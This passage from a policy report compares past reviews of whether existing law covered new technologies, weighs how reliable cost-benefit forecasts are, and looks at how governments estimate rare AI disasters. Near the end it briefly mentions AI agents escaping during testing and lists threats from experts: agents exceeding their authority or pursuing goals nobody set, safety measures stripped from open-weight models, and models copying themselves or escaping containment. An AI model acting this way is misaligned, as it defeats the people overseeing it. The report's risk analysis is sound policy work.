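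Some rules depended on knowledge that nobody had. Australia's food standards, for instance, barred a material from contact with food if that contact was "likely to cause bodily harm", which no one could yet show for nanomaterials. Other rules relied on toxicity tests developed for ordinary chemicals, or on foreign and international documents that might not deal with nanomaterials. Exemptions for research also mattered more than usual because much of the technology was still in the laboratory. The EU AI Act's research exemption raises the same problem.

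When the government released the review in 2008, Lab Online's *Shaping up to the nanotechnology challenge* (2008) reported that there was no immediate need for major change but that many areas might need amending. The chemicals regulator then acted on part of the list. *Australia Announces Adjustments To NICNAS New Chemicals Processes For Industrial Nanomaterials* (Bergeson, 2010) describes special procedures, starting in January 2011, for industrial nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals. According to the union safety site OHS Reps, companies had to notify the regulator of these materials whatever the quantity, so weight thresholds were no longer a problem for them. But the regulator postponed action on the tiny forms of existing chemicals, the problem that the reviewers thought might matter most, until a wider review of the scheme was complete.

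The European Commission asked much the same question about EU law. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, did not mention nanomaterials, but they fell within its definition of a "substance". The Commission therefore concluded in *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008) that current law covered the risks "to a large extent" and could deal with them. The better-known wording, that the law "covers in principle" the potential risks, comes from a European Parliament summary.

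The Commission's reading of the statute was sound. A company had to register any substance it made or imported in amounts of at least one tonne a year, and to write a safety report at ten tonnes. If it began selling a nanoscale version of a registered chemical, it had to update the registration. The Commission also admitted that scientists did not yet fully understand the properties and risks of nanomaterials, that companies would have to use existing tests until better ones were available, and that the thresholds might need to change.

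Parliament thought these admissions undermined the conclusion, and in April 2009 it voted by 362 to 4 for a resolution rejecting it, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*. Members argued that without suitable data and methods for assessing risk, the law was "effectively unable to address" the risks of nanomaterials. They asked the Commission to review all the relevant law within two years and to compile a public inventory of nanomaterials on the market by June 2011.

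The two institutions agreed on most of the facts. The Commission had shown that a duty existed, but Parliament doubted that anyone could carry it out properly. Parliament had the better argument if a gap means a harm that no duty *effectively* addresses. A company with no valid test for a substance it must assess can comply with the law and still learn nothing useful about the danger.

In July 2009, the European Commission adopted a formal reply, the *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* (2009). Its next full review, the *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012), came three and a half years after the resolution. EUbusiness describes the review as a response to Parliament's criticism. The Commission still regarded REACH as the right framework but now accepted that REACH needed specific requirements for nanomaterials.

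In December 2018 the Commission amended the technical annexes of REACH to require companies to identify the nanoscale forms of their chemicals and provide safety information on them. The amendments applied from January 2020, more than eleven years after the original finding. They kept the registration threshold at one tonne a year. France had meanwhile set up its own compulsory register, with a threshold of 100 grams a year.

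### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Companies trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". In the 1990s, American law generally required futures, one type of derivative, to trade on a regulated exchange. If a court decided that a privately negotiated swap was a future, the contract might be unenforceable.

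In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether the private derivatives market needed stricter rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected that just asking would unsettle the market, and Congress barred her agency from acting for six months. That September the Federal Reserve organised a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose derivatives had a notional value (the sums used to calculate payments) of more than $1 trillion.

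The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of those four bodies, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* in November 1999, after Born had left office. The group unanimously recommended excluding most private financial derivatives from the Commodity Exchange Act when the parties were sophisticated.

It argued that large institutions could protect themselves and had good reason to watch the finances of the firms they traded with. It added that regulators already had some oversight, because most dealers were banks or securities firms or belonged to groups that included them, and that financial derivatives were hard to manipulate. Its main argument was that legal uncertainty was itself a risk, since doubts about whether contracts were enforceable could cause losses and drive business abroad.

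Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. It went further than the group had advised by also exempting much private trading in energy derivatives. The group had wanted the law to keep covering commodities in finite supply, since their prices are easier to manipulate.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis of 2007 and 2008, reported that outstanding private derivatives worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007. The insurer AIG had sold many of these swaps without setting aside enough money to meet its obligations. When the housing market fell, the government committed more than $180 billion to prevent AIG's collapse.

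The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The inquiry's six Democratic appointees endorsed the report, and its four Republican appointees dissented. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government housing policy. The majority's case is strongest for AIG, whose unregulated contracts led directly to a public rescue. It is harder to show that regulators would have prevented the wider crisis if they had kept their powers, because they also failed to restrain mortgage lending and bank borrowing that they had the power to regulate.

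The working group could have known about part of the problem from *Financial Derivatives*, a 1994 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office warned that affiliates of securities and insurance firms were dealing in derivatives with little or no federal oversight. AIG sold its swaps through an affiliate of this kind. The office wanted federal regulation of the safety and soundness of every major dealer.

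The Act also made the finding difficult to correct. In biotechnology, an agency could at least try to rewrite its rules when methods changed, but after 2000 the derivatives regulators could see their market growing and had no authority to impose capital or reporting requirements on most of it. Congress restored much of that authority in 2010, after the financial crisis.

### Electronic signatures

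Many American laws required a contract to be "in writing" or "signed", and by the late 1990s companies wanted to know whether an email or a click would count. It probably would, since courts had accepted telegrams and typed names. But state laws differed, and a bank that planned to sign a million contracts online needed more certainty.

Congress settled most of the legal questions about electronic signatures and contracts with one main rule in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000. A signature, contract or record may not be denied legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". The Act left the rest of contract law alone, so a forged electronic signature is still a forgery, and a contract obtained by fraud can still be challenged. It excluded wills, most family law documents and certain urgent notices, such as eviction notices and recalls of dangerous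 products. Congress also told the Commerce Department to report within three years on whether consumers still needed these exclusions.

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 had been more ambitious than the federal rule. It favoured one technology and set up a scheme to license the companies that would vouch for people's identities. Businesses made little use of it, and the state repealed it in 2006, while the federal rule remains in force.

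The 2000 Act dealt with what Bennett Moses calls uncertainty. The purpose of the signature requirement was clear and electronic methods could serve it, so lawmakers only had to remove doubt about whether the electronic form was valid. They did not have to decide how safe a product should be or who should pay for preventing a new kind of harm. The Act's success therefore supports narrow amendments where the old rule still makes sense, but it is weak support for them where nobody has yet decided what developers should have to do.

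### Automated cars

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and need no government approval before selling them. Regulators wrote those standards on the assumption that a human would be driving, and defined the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. In 2016 the transport department wanted to know which standards would prevent companies from certifying automated vehicles.

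In *Review of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for Automated Vehicles*, Kim, Perlman and colleagues (2016), at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe research centre, searched the standards for explicit and implied references to a driver. They then tested the standards against 13 imagined vehicles, from ordinary cars with limited automation to driverless designs with unusual cabins.

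Reviewers of vehicle safety standards found few obstacles to automated vehicles of conventional design, mainly in the standards on brakes and on preventing theft and rollaway, but many for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, or with seats facing backwards. For example, a standard that requires the driver to be able to see a warning light makes little sense in a car with no driver.

This search for rules that obstruct also exposed a missing rule. A maker could sell an automated car with a steering wheel if it met the standards, even though none of them tested whether the software drove safely. An official looking only for obstacles would have counted that as good news, while one checking whether the law protects other people on the road would have seen a gap.

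In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes US vehicle safety standards, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. This gave it evidence but did not set a standard for the software. In 2022 it rewrote its occupant protection standards so they could be applied to vehicles without manual controls. The agency could still order recalls if software proved dangerous after sale, but it had no performance test that an automated driver had to pass before sale.

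Volpe's researchers said their reassuring finding held only if the vehicle did not depart far from conventional design, so a later official could easily see when it no longer applied. The phrase "generally well suited" includes no condition that would let an official do the same.

### How accurate the economic forecasts were

Economists can test an impact assessment more directly than lawyers can test a gap analysis, because an impact assessment contains numerical forecasts. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, mostly American environmental or workplace safety rules. They treated a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later figure. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

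That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about one time in 80. People therefore often cite the study as proof that regulators exaggerate what their rules will cost.

Forecasts of the total cost of rules from the EPA and the workplace safety regulator were too high largely because the rules produced less protection than officials expected. Some companies had already cut their pollution, so the baseline was wrong, and others did not comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit of protection were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as too high.

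Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to each install a $1 million filter, for a total cost of $100 million. If only 60 install one at that price, the actual cost is $60 million, and the forecast looks much too pessimistic. But if each filter does the same good, the public benefit from cleaner air also falls by 40%, so the ratio of benefits to costs doesn't change.

Harrington and his colleagues did find that officials consistently overestimated unit costs for one group of rules, those that used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let companies choose the cheapest way to comply, and companies found ways that the forecasters had not expected.

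Later studies also looked at benefits. The White House budget office's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) compared forecast and actual benefit-cost ratios for 47 rules. The forecast ratio was accurate for 11, too high for 22 and too low for 14. This suggests some optimism about regulation, but if forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

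Harrington (2006) extended the comparison to 61 rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*. Sixteen of the forecast benefit-cost ratios were accurate, and the other 45 were split almost evenly between too high and too low. He concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits but that their ratios showed no clear bias. The EPA's *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (2014) examined four cases in more depth. It found some signs that the agency had overestimated costs, but the data were too limited for a general conclusion.

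For readers of a new assessment, the inaccuracy of earlier forecasts matters more than their uncertain bias. Only about a quarter of the forecast ratios in the two larger studies came within 25% of the later figure. A finding that benefits exceed costs by 10% is therefore very weak evidence that they do, but a tenfold difference is likely to hold despite errors of the usual size.

These samples contain only rules that governments adopted and somebody later chose to study, and the budget office warned that its 47 were not a representative sample. If an assessment wrongly persuades ministers to reject a good rule, that mistake never appears in the data. Most of the rules dealt with pollution, injuries and other harms that occur every year, so the results provide almost no evidence about forecasts of rare disasters, where errors may also be more one-sided.

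### What a few remembered cases can show

Six well-known legal reviews (counting the Australian and European ones separately) cannot show how often governments miss a gap. Suppose three of the six missed something important. Even if the six were a random sample of all such reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 12% to 88%.

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the derivatives report because a financial crisis followed. If the market had stayed small, few people outside the industry would know about the report. Many other reviews must have found existing law adequate and never needed revisiting, and historians have little reason to write about them. Needless laws are also easy to forget, as Utah's was, so the bias runs in both directions.

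How well an earlier review turned out also depends on the standard used to judge it. American biotechnology law did rather well judged by known harm, but badly judged by whether it kept covering the products its authors had in mind. Advocates can present either result as the lesson of history.

A single well-documented case can still show officials how a review goes wrong and what weakness to look for elsewhere. Whether American crop law covered a plant depended on how developers had made it. European chemicals law applied only above a certain quantity, so a company could stay below that quantity and still sell a product of concern. In the American and European reviews of nanomaterials, the law relied on tests that did not yet work. American car standards were written for cars with a human driver, which new vehicles might not have.

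Laws on advanced AI already have several of these features, including the computing thresholds in California and New York and the EU's reliance on immature tests. A reviewer can use the earlier cases to decide what to examine first, though they don't prove that these provisions will fail.

### Wrong when made, or out of date

A finding that turns out badly may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right and later become outdated. To tell which, one can ask whether a careful reviewer with the evidence available at the time would have found the gap. Officials need to know because the remedies differ. Better analysis would have prevented an error made at the start, but even a careful working group could not have foreseen in 1986 how people would engineer crops in 2016.

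The European Commission's finding on nanomaterials was wrong when it was made, at least as a claim about effective protection. The problem could be seen without a new scientific discovery or product, because the Commission's own paper recorded the missing knowledge. Parliament explained the consequence ten months later.

The American decision to leave crops to plant pest law mostly became outdated. The 1987 rules suited the methods that most developers used at the time, but the gap widened as developers adopted other methods. Fogleman's objection about research suggests that other parts of the framework were doubtful from the start. Scientists had identified the problem with crops by 2000, so the failure after that was not acting on what reviewers had found.

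The reviewers of derivatives had a warning about unregulated dealers and the recent example of Long-Term Capital Management, but they could hardly have known how large the market in credit default swaps would become. Their greater mistake was to recommend a permanent exclusion based on the market as it was described in 1999. If Congress had made the exclusion expire after five years unless renewed, members would have had to reconsider it in 2005, when credit default swaps were already growing fast.

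A finding of "no gap" therefore needs an expiry date and a list of the facts it depends on, so that someone can notice when one changes. A date alone may prompt a new review too late. According to the National Academies, the White House memo behind the 2017 biotechnology study anticipated an outside analysis at least every five years. That interval is far too long for AI. An official who finds that existing law adequately covers AI agents because they cannot yet do damage outside a test environment should repeat the review as soon as an agent does such damage.

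Repeating a review helps only if somebody can act on the result. The Australian reviewers found the right gaps and the regulator closed some of them, while the European Commission took six years after its second review to amend REACH. A government that decides to wait can shorten such delays by naming the body that will repeat the review and by leaving regulators the power to collect information in the meantime. In 2021, the American car safety agency could order companies to report crashes because it already had that power. The derivatives regulators had lost that power for most of the market, so they learned about AIG's position at the same time as everyone else.

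## Why these methods favour harms that can be counted soon

The benefit-cost ratios in old impact assessments showed no clear bias, but most of them concerned harms that recur every year. The usual methods give less weight to a harm that is new, rare or years away than to an equally large harm that officials can count today. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Environmental Projects*, an article about the same tendency in environmental policy, calls it a bias, meaning "systematic error" rather than prejudice, so an honest analyst can produce it by following the manual.

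### Benefits without a price

A rule's costs are billed to somebody, but its benefits are harder to count because they are accidents or illnesses that don't happen. Milford (2026), in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, describes the three estimates that the EPA has traditionally made for an air pollution rule: how much the rule will reduce people's exposure, how many deaths and illnesses that will prevent, and what preventing them is worth. If data are missing for any of these estimates, the benefit gets no dollar figure, and anyone who adds up the dollar figures counts it as zero. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 EPA analyses and found that in 80% of them, a lack of data had led the agency to leave out benefits that it described as important.

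In January 2026 the EPA left out benefits that it knew how to estimate. It issued emission standards for combustion turbines, a type of generator that powers some data centres, and calculated what the standards would cost industry, but it only listed the health effects of the pollution. The agency said its earlier methods had given the public a "false sense of precision". Yet its 2024 proposal for the same turbines had handled uncertainty in the usual way, giving a low and a high estimate because two large studies found different risks of death. The costs are uncertain too, because the agency cannot know how many turbines companies will build. Fraas and colleagues report that the EPA now wants outside review of its methods before it estimates these health effects "even for informational purposes". They expect health to become less prominent in policy decisions as a result.

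An analyst studying a rule on advanced AI would lack data at every step. Nobody has measured how much a testing rule would reduce the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, and there are no past epidemics of that kind to count. Insurers' methods are little help. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the risks of the most capable models, finds that even advanced cyberinsurance methods rely almost entirely on observed losses and claims.

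A reader can spot the problem in a summary table that gives costs in dollars and benefits in words, and then in the conclusion drawn from it. Reporting costs of $50 million and benefits of unknown size is fair, but calling the result a net cost of $50 million is a mistake.

Missing figures can also favour regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites a White House count of 30 major rules from the 2023 fiscal year, of which 36.7% did not quantify either costs or benefits. It quotes the Chicago law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who warn that agencies may be using unquantified benefits to justify rules without knowing whether those benefits exceed the costs. Milford adds that companies also lose when an agency stops counting benefits, because a balanced study might have shown that a rule went too far.

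### A baseline that stands still

Officials have evidence only about the present, so they tend to assume that the present will continue. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, notes that the first draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, did not mention general-purpose systems. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later and had 100 million users within two months.

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs the public $100 million this year, and a rule would prevent half of it. If fraud stays level, the rule prevents $250 million of losses over five years. If fraud doubles every year, the five-year total is $3.1 billion and the rule prevents $1.55 billion. If the rule costs $1 billion, its benefits exceed its cost only under the second baseline.

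A reader can detect a frozen baseline by checking the date of the newest data, the models that the analyst considered and any assumption about growth. Often there is no such assumption, which is harmless in a study of kettles but an error in a study of AI. Correcting for growth can also overstate the harm, because defences improve too and developers may fix a problem without being told to. An analyst should therefore compare several dated forecasts rather than adopt the most alarming one.

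Waiting for better data also has a drawback. Kolt cites David Collingridge's dilemma that people can't predict a technology's social effects while it is young, but by the time they can, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

### Who gets asked and who replies

When officials ask regulators about AI, each tends to answer for its own remit, as the British ones did in Parliament. Every answer may be true, but a ministry that combines them and finds no gap may have overlooked harms that no single regulator covers. Livermore (2022) gives the example of Covid-19 in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, an essay for LawAI. Different American agencies monitored outbreaks, developed vaccines and distributed medical supplies, while states and cities took many of the decisions. Earlier coronavirus outbreaks had given ample warning, but no agency had a clear mandate to prepare for a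 severe pandemic. An official who approved vaccines could still have reported, correctly, that her own powers were adequate.

Asking regulators about their remits is a sensible way to begin, but it is a mistake to stop there. Readers can check the questionnaire, usually in an annex, to see whether regulators were also asked which neighbouring harms they have no power to address and who they expect to deal with those harms.

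Public consultation has a related weakness. If the imaginary testing rule that costs ten developers $5 million a year each brought benefits of $100 million a year to 340 million Americans, each American would gain about 29 cents a year. A developer has good reason to pay lawyers and economists to oppose the rule, but few people would write to a ministry over 29 cents. Officials therefore receive detailed evidence about the costs and very little about the benefits, although the benefits are twice as large. Livermore points out that when the danger is global and long-term, most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they don't vote either.

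Livermore accepts that established firms may welcome a rule that keeps out competitors. Whether companies support or oppose a rule, the list of respondents will show how much of the evidence came from them. Officials can't change who has most at stake, but they can commission their own estimate of the rule's benefits.

### Budgets that count only costs

The US regulatory budget has this imbalance built in. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* measures all results as costs or cost savings. The imbalance is visible when a large figure for "savings" has no estimate of lost benefits beside it.

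A regulatory budget counts only costs, just as a family budget records only spending. This is defensible if an agency ranks its rules by net benefit before it cuts, because a limit on total costs can then make it give up the least useful ones. Livermore objects that Trump's first-term version, which required two repeals for each new rule, contained nothing to ensure that agencies ranked their rules this way.

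### Rounding small risks to zero

The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, as Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. In 1983, for example, it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume in environmental reviews of new reactors that permanently buried waste would release no radiation, although the commission had admitted that this was uncertain. The Court did so partly because the commission had used cautious figures elsewhere in the same calculation.

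Without such an offset, rounding can hide a real harm. Milford reports that under some past administrations, the EPA assumed that cutting fine-particle pollution below 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air brought no benefit. Recent studies of very large groups have linked the particles to early death below that level, with no apparent threshold.

Some agencies ignore any risk below a fixed probability, which Phillips-Robins calls arbitrary. An agency that ignored anything less likely than one in 10,000 a year would study a one-in-100 annual chance of an accident that kills 50 people, which is half an expected death a year. But it would ignore a one-in-100,000 annual chance of an epidemic that kills ten million, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Small risks also add up. If 100 independent disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening this decade, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%.

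Rounding a small probability down to zero is a reasonable shortcut when the probability multiplied by the size of the harm is still small. Readers should be suspicious of words such as "remote", "speculative" or "negligible" when they appear without a number.

### No proposal, no analysis

All these faults affect studies that have already begun. Livermore thinks the main fault is procedural and comes earlier. An American agency prepares a cost-benefit analysis for OIRA to review only after it has decided to propose a rule. He agrees that the methods need work (discounting at 5% a year reduces a trillion-dollar harm 500 years away to about $25), but better methods can't help with a risk that no agency proposes to regulate, because no analysis is prepared for it.

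Agencies take on projects because Congress orders a rule, a lawsuit forces one, a new president arrives with a programme, or an interest group files a petition. They don't have to show that the chosen project would do more good than a neglected one. Judges ask whether a rule is reasonable, but they generally won't hear an argument that the agency should have worked on something else. The law lets people sue over inaction, but Livermore calls the provision "nearly a dead letter" because they so rarely succeed.

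This arrangement would work if agencies always tried to regulate too much, because they would propose every rule their powers allowed and reviewers would reject the bad ones. Some economists expect agencies to behave this way, including William Niskanen, who argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates to raise their pay and prestige. Livermore replies that a larger budget doesn't directly raise an agency head's salary and often brings controversy, and that some appointees want to shrink their agencies. A new rule can take years of work and still lose in court, while an agency that does nothing avoids most of this trouble. Agencies can also face pressure to act when the White House wants action or a scandal breaks, as one did over contaminated drinking water in Flint, Michigan.

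Catastrophic risks seldom get that push. Many span several agencies' legal mandates or fall outside them, and politicians gain little by protecting foreigners and future generations. People also find very small probabilities hard to think about, and prefer not to think about disasters they feel unable to prevent. The EPA regulates air pollution, but in 2022 Livermore could find no agency with a comparable role for advanced AI. Phillips-Robins, writing in the same month, knew of no public regulatory study that put a value on mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI.

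Livermore's remedy is a government-wide review of catastrophic risks. The president would order the review, and OIRA would lead it with a working group from other agencies. After taking public comments, the group would have to recommend reforms within 300 days of the order. It would look for measures with high net benefits, including research funding and new legislation, rather than adopt a general rule of precaution.

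There are modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to act. Perhaps the most successful urged the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, agencies searched their existing rules and identified several hundred possible improvements. Livermore concedes that that search may have delayed more valuable work, and that OIRA would need more staff for a new review.

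Livermore's argument explains how a government can employ excellent economists and still have no estimate of a very large risk. It applies beyond the United States, because officials in Canberra and Brussels also begin an impact assessment with a proposal. His claim that procedure is the main fault is less convincing. He believes that some available measures against catastrophic risks would pass even today's cost-benefit tests, but he works through no example, and a review of AI risks would soon lack the numbers those tests need.

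The same procedure also lets governments take drastic action without analysis. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. An export-control order against one company is not a proposed rule, so it does not require the usual study of costs and benefits.

### A count of disaster words

If agencies neglect unlikely disasters, we might expect their regulations to mention them rarely. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often they do in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They listed 20 main terms for *tail risks* (risks of low probability and high consequence), with variations on each. The terms included "black swan", "catastrophic risk" and "low probability high impact". Two specialists in regulation judged whether each term captured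 the idea. The team then used a computer program to search for the terms in the entire Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules.

The search found the terms 160 times, in the rules of only 13 agencies. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation accounted for 136 (85%), and one of its regulations is called "Catastrophic Risk Protection Endorsement". All three of the EPA's matches came from its rules on employees' claims for personal property. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had none, although preventing rare and terrible accidents is a large part of its work.

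The researchers discarded this count as invalid, so it does not prove that American regulators ignore disasters. Their two specialists agreed on just 46% of the terms, which is no better than chance. The text of a regulation is also a poor guide to what an agency's staff do from day to day.

The researchers kept the results of five interviews with experts on federal regulation. Two of the five said that no agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, while others named the EPA, the Department of Homeland Security or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With only five experts, who disagreed, the interviews are weak evidence for Livermore's view, though better than the word count.

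### Kolt on overlooked catastrophes

Kolt finds that legislators, who can act without waiting for an agency, also overlook AI catastrophes. He calls these "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Developers compete to build the most capable system and bear little of the damage it might do to society, so he doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. The drafters of the EU's law treated AI much like a consumer product and concentrated on immediate risks to individuals. Conventional risk analysis also leads policymakers to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify.

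Kolt identified three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time. They dealt poorly with general-purpose models, where one flaw can spread to every product built on the model. They barely addressed deliberate misuse, even though researchers had adapted a drug-discovery model to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. They also neglected slow damage to institutions, such as the effect of manipulative content on elections.

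He wants governments to track what new models can do and to try several unrelated kinds of regulation at once, so that if one fails, the others don't fail with it. He thinks they should give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. But he opposes putting safety above everything else, because heavy restrictions could hold back useful AI, including tools that make AI safer.

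The EU has since addressed part of this criticism with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties after ChatGPT's release drew political attention to a gap that the formal process had missed. The Act kept exemptions for research, which Kolt had also criticised. The escapes of AI agents during testing in 2026 show why those exemptions matter.

However, his category is too broad. Researchers can already study how recommendation algorithms affect political division, so this harm does not need the special treatment he proposes for events nobody can foresee.

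### The case for counting

People can imagine a disaster from almost any technology. Phillips-Robins recalls that some scientists saw a tiny chance that a particle accelerator would create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero outweighs the value of the research, and regulators would have to ban the machine merely because someone had suggested the risk. He argues that officials should trust a claim less as it becomes more extravagant. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be true, but a claim that it will save billions probably rests on a miscalculation. Officials can stop such claims with little effort by asking for data.

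It also guards against harmful precautions. In another of his examples, a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term danger. A regulator who considered only the worst case would reject the drug.

Near-term harms have real victims. Kolt himself lists racially biased tools for predicting reoffending and medical chatbots that promoted self-harm. Staff who spend a year modelling a hypothetical disaster cannot spend that year helping these people. Farber (2022) points out in *Unquantified Benefits* that more elaborate analysis takes staff time and money, and delays rules that may have large benefits.

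Where data exist, counting costs and benefits has helped regulators defend strong rules. Milford cites a 2017 White House report that estimated the benefits of 26 EPA air rules from the previous decade at $181 billion to $665 billion and their costs at $42 billion to $50 billion.

Governments can also overreact. Livermore accepts that people overestimate risks they dread or can easily picture, and that films have made some catastrophes easy to picture. Sunstein warns in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that strong emotions and self-interested sources can lead agencies into mistakes. A requirement to estimate costs and benefits at least makes a parliament pause before it legislates. If it legislates the week after an AI incident, it may ban exactly what went wrong and miss the next danger.

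### Evidence is not the same as a price

These are good reasons to demand evidence, but evidence need not be a dollar figure. American companies added lead to petrol for fifty years despite early warnings about health, according to the Center for Progressive Regulation, a group critical of cost-benefit analysis. In the 1970s the EPA ordered about 80% of the lead removed because of concerns that were "serious, but not precisely quantified". The agency had good reason to think lead was poisoning people, and waiting for an exact estimate of the damage would have prolonged the poisoning.

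A strict standard of proof can be defensible even when it understates benefits. The EPA counted only health effects that air pollution causes or probably causes. It left out reproductive effects, calling the evidence for them "suggestive". Public health groups wanted a looser standard and opponents of regulation a stricter one, but the agency followed its standard openly, so readers could allow for the omission. The turbine rule is harder to defend because the agency cited uncertainty as its reason for omitting the benefits but still published the costs.

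The EPA's standard relies on repeated studies of people who have already breathed polluted air. Nobody can study the victims of an AI disaster that has never happened, so an agency that applied the standard to AI would exclude every such disaster, however likely. Officials would need other evidence, such as tests of what models can do and the judgement of specialists.

Ministers may still decide to help people whom biased software is already harming before they guard against an epidemic that may never come. That is a legitimate political priority if they have seen an honest account of both dangers. If the assessment leaves out the epidemic, the analyst has in effect made the decision for them.

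## Estimating how likely and how severe rare AI disasters are

To assess a disaster that has never happened, officials have to estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They have no past cases to base the estimate on, but they can ask specialists, build it from smaller estimates that are easier to check, or look at what today's models can do. Governments already make such estimates for other rare events, such as the failure of an entire national power grid.

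### The British risk grid

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores.

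The five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact is rated from minor to catastrophic and covers deaths, economic cost, disruption of essential services and several other kinds of harm. The impact scale is logarithmic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so each step up multiplies the harm. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

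The likelihood score covers the next two years for deliberate acts and the next five for all other risks, because malicious threats change faster. A score of 4 therefore means an annual chance of roughly 1–6% for a flood but 2.5–13% for a cyberattack.

Wide bands make it easier for experts to agree, and the written scenario ensures they are scoring the same event. The grid works less well for extremes because its lowest likelihood band includes both a one-in-600 and a one-in-a-million chance, and its highest impact band has no upper limit. Leaving out the extremes can also exclude most of the danger from the assessment, as can happen when an agency ignores every risk below a fixed probability.

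AI has no entry of its own on the grid. The government classes it as a chronic risk, one that erodes security or prosperity over many years, and assesses it by a different method. Departments must still show how AI worsens the sudden events on the grid, such as cyberattacks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister replied that the science department's separate AI risk register covers them, but he gave no estimates (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The chronic category suits a slow loss of jobs better than an AI-assisted epidemic, which would arrive suddenly. The grid has entries for biological and similar attacks, but their scores don't show how much AI adds to the risk.

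### The Australian Stress Test

In 2025, advocates of stronger AI rules applied the British method to Australia, which has no national risk assessment. They recruited 64 experts in AI and governance for the exercise, which they called the AI Legislation Stress Test. They describe it in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the defence and security website The Strategist.

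The experts assessed five threats:

- AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy, for example because they make things up
- agents that pursue goals their users never set, or exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models after somebody has removed the safety measures
- models that give more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks
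- a developer's loss of control over a model that copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment

For each threat, they estimated the chance that it would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic cost) within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), access to dangerous capabilities ranked first among the threats that experts assessed. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50% and its severity at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion of damage, a year in Australia. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%. The article gives no death toll for loss of control but compares it to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. Depending on the threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts rated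 current government measures inadequate, including 86% for misuse of open-weight models and 80% for agents that exceed their instructions.

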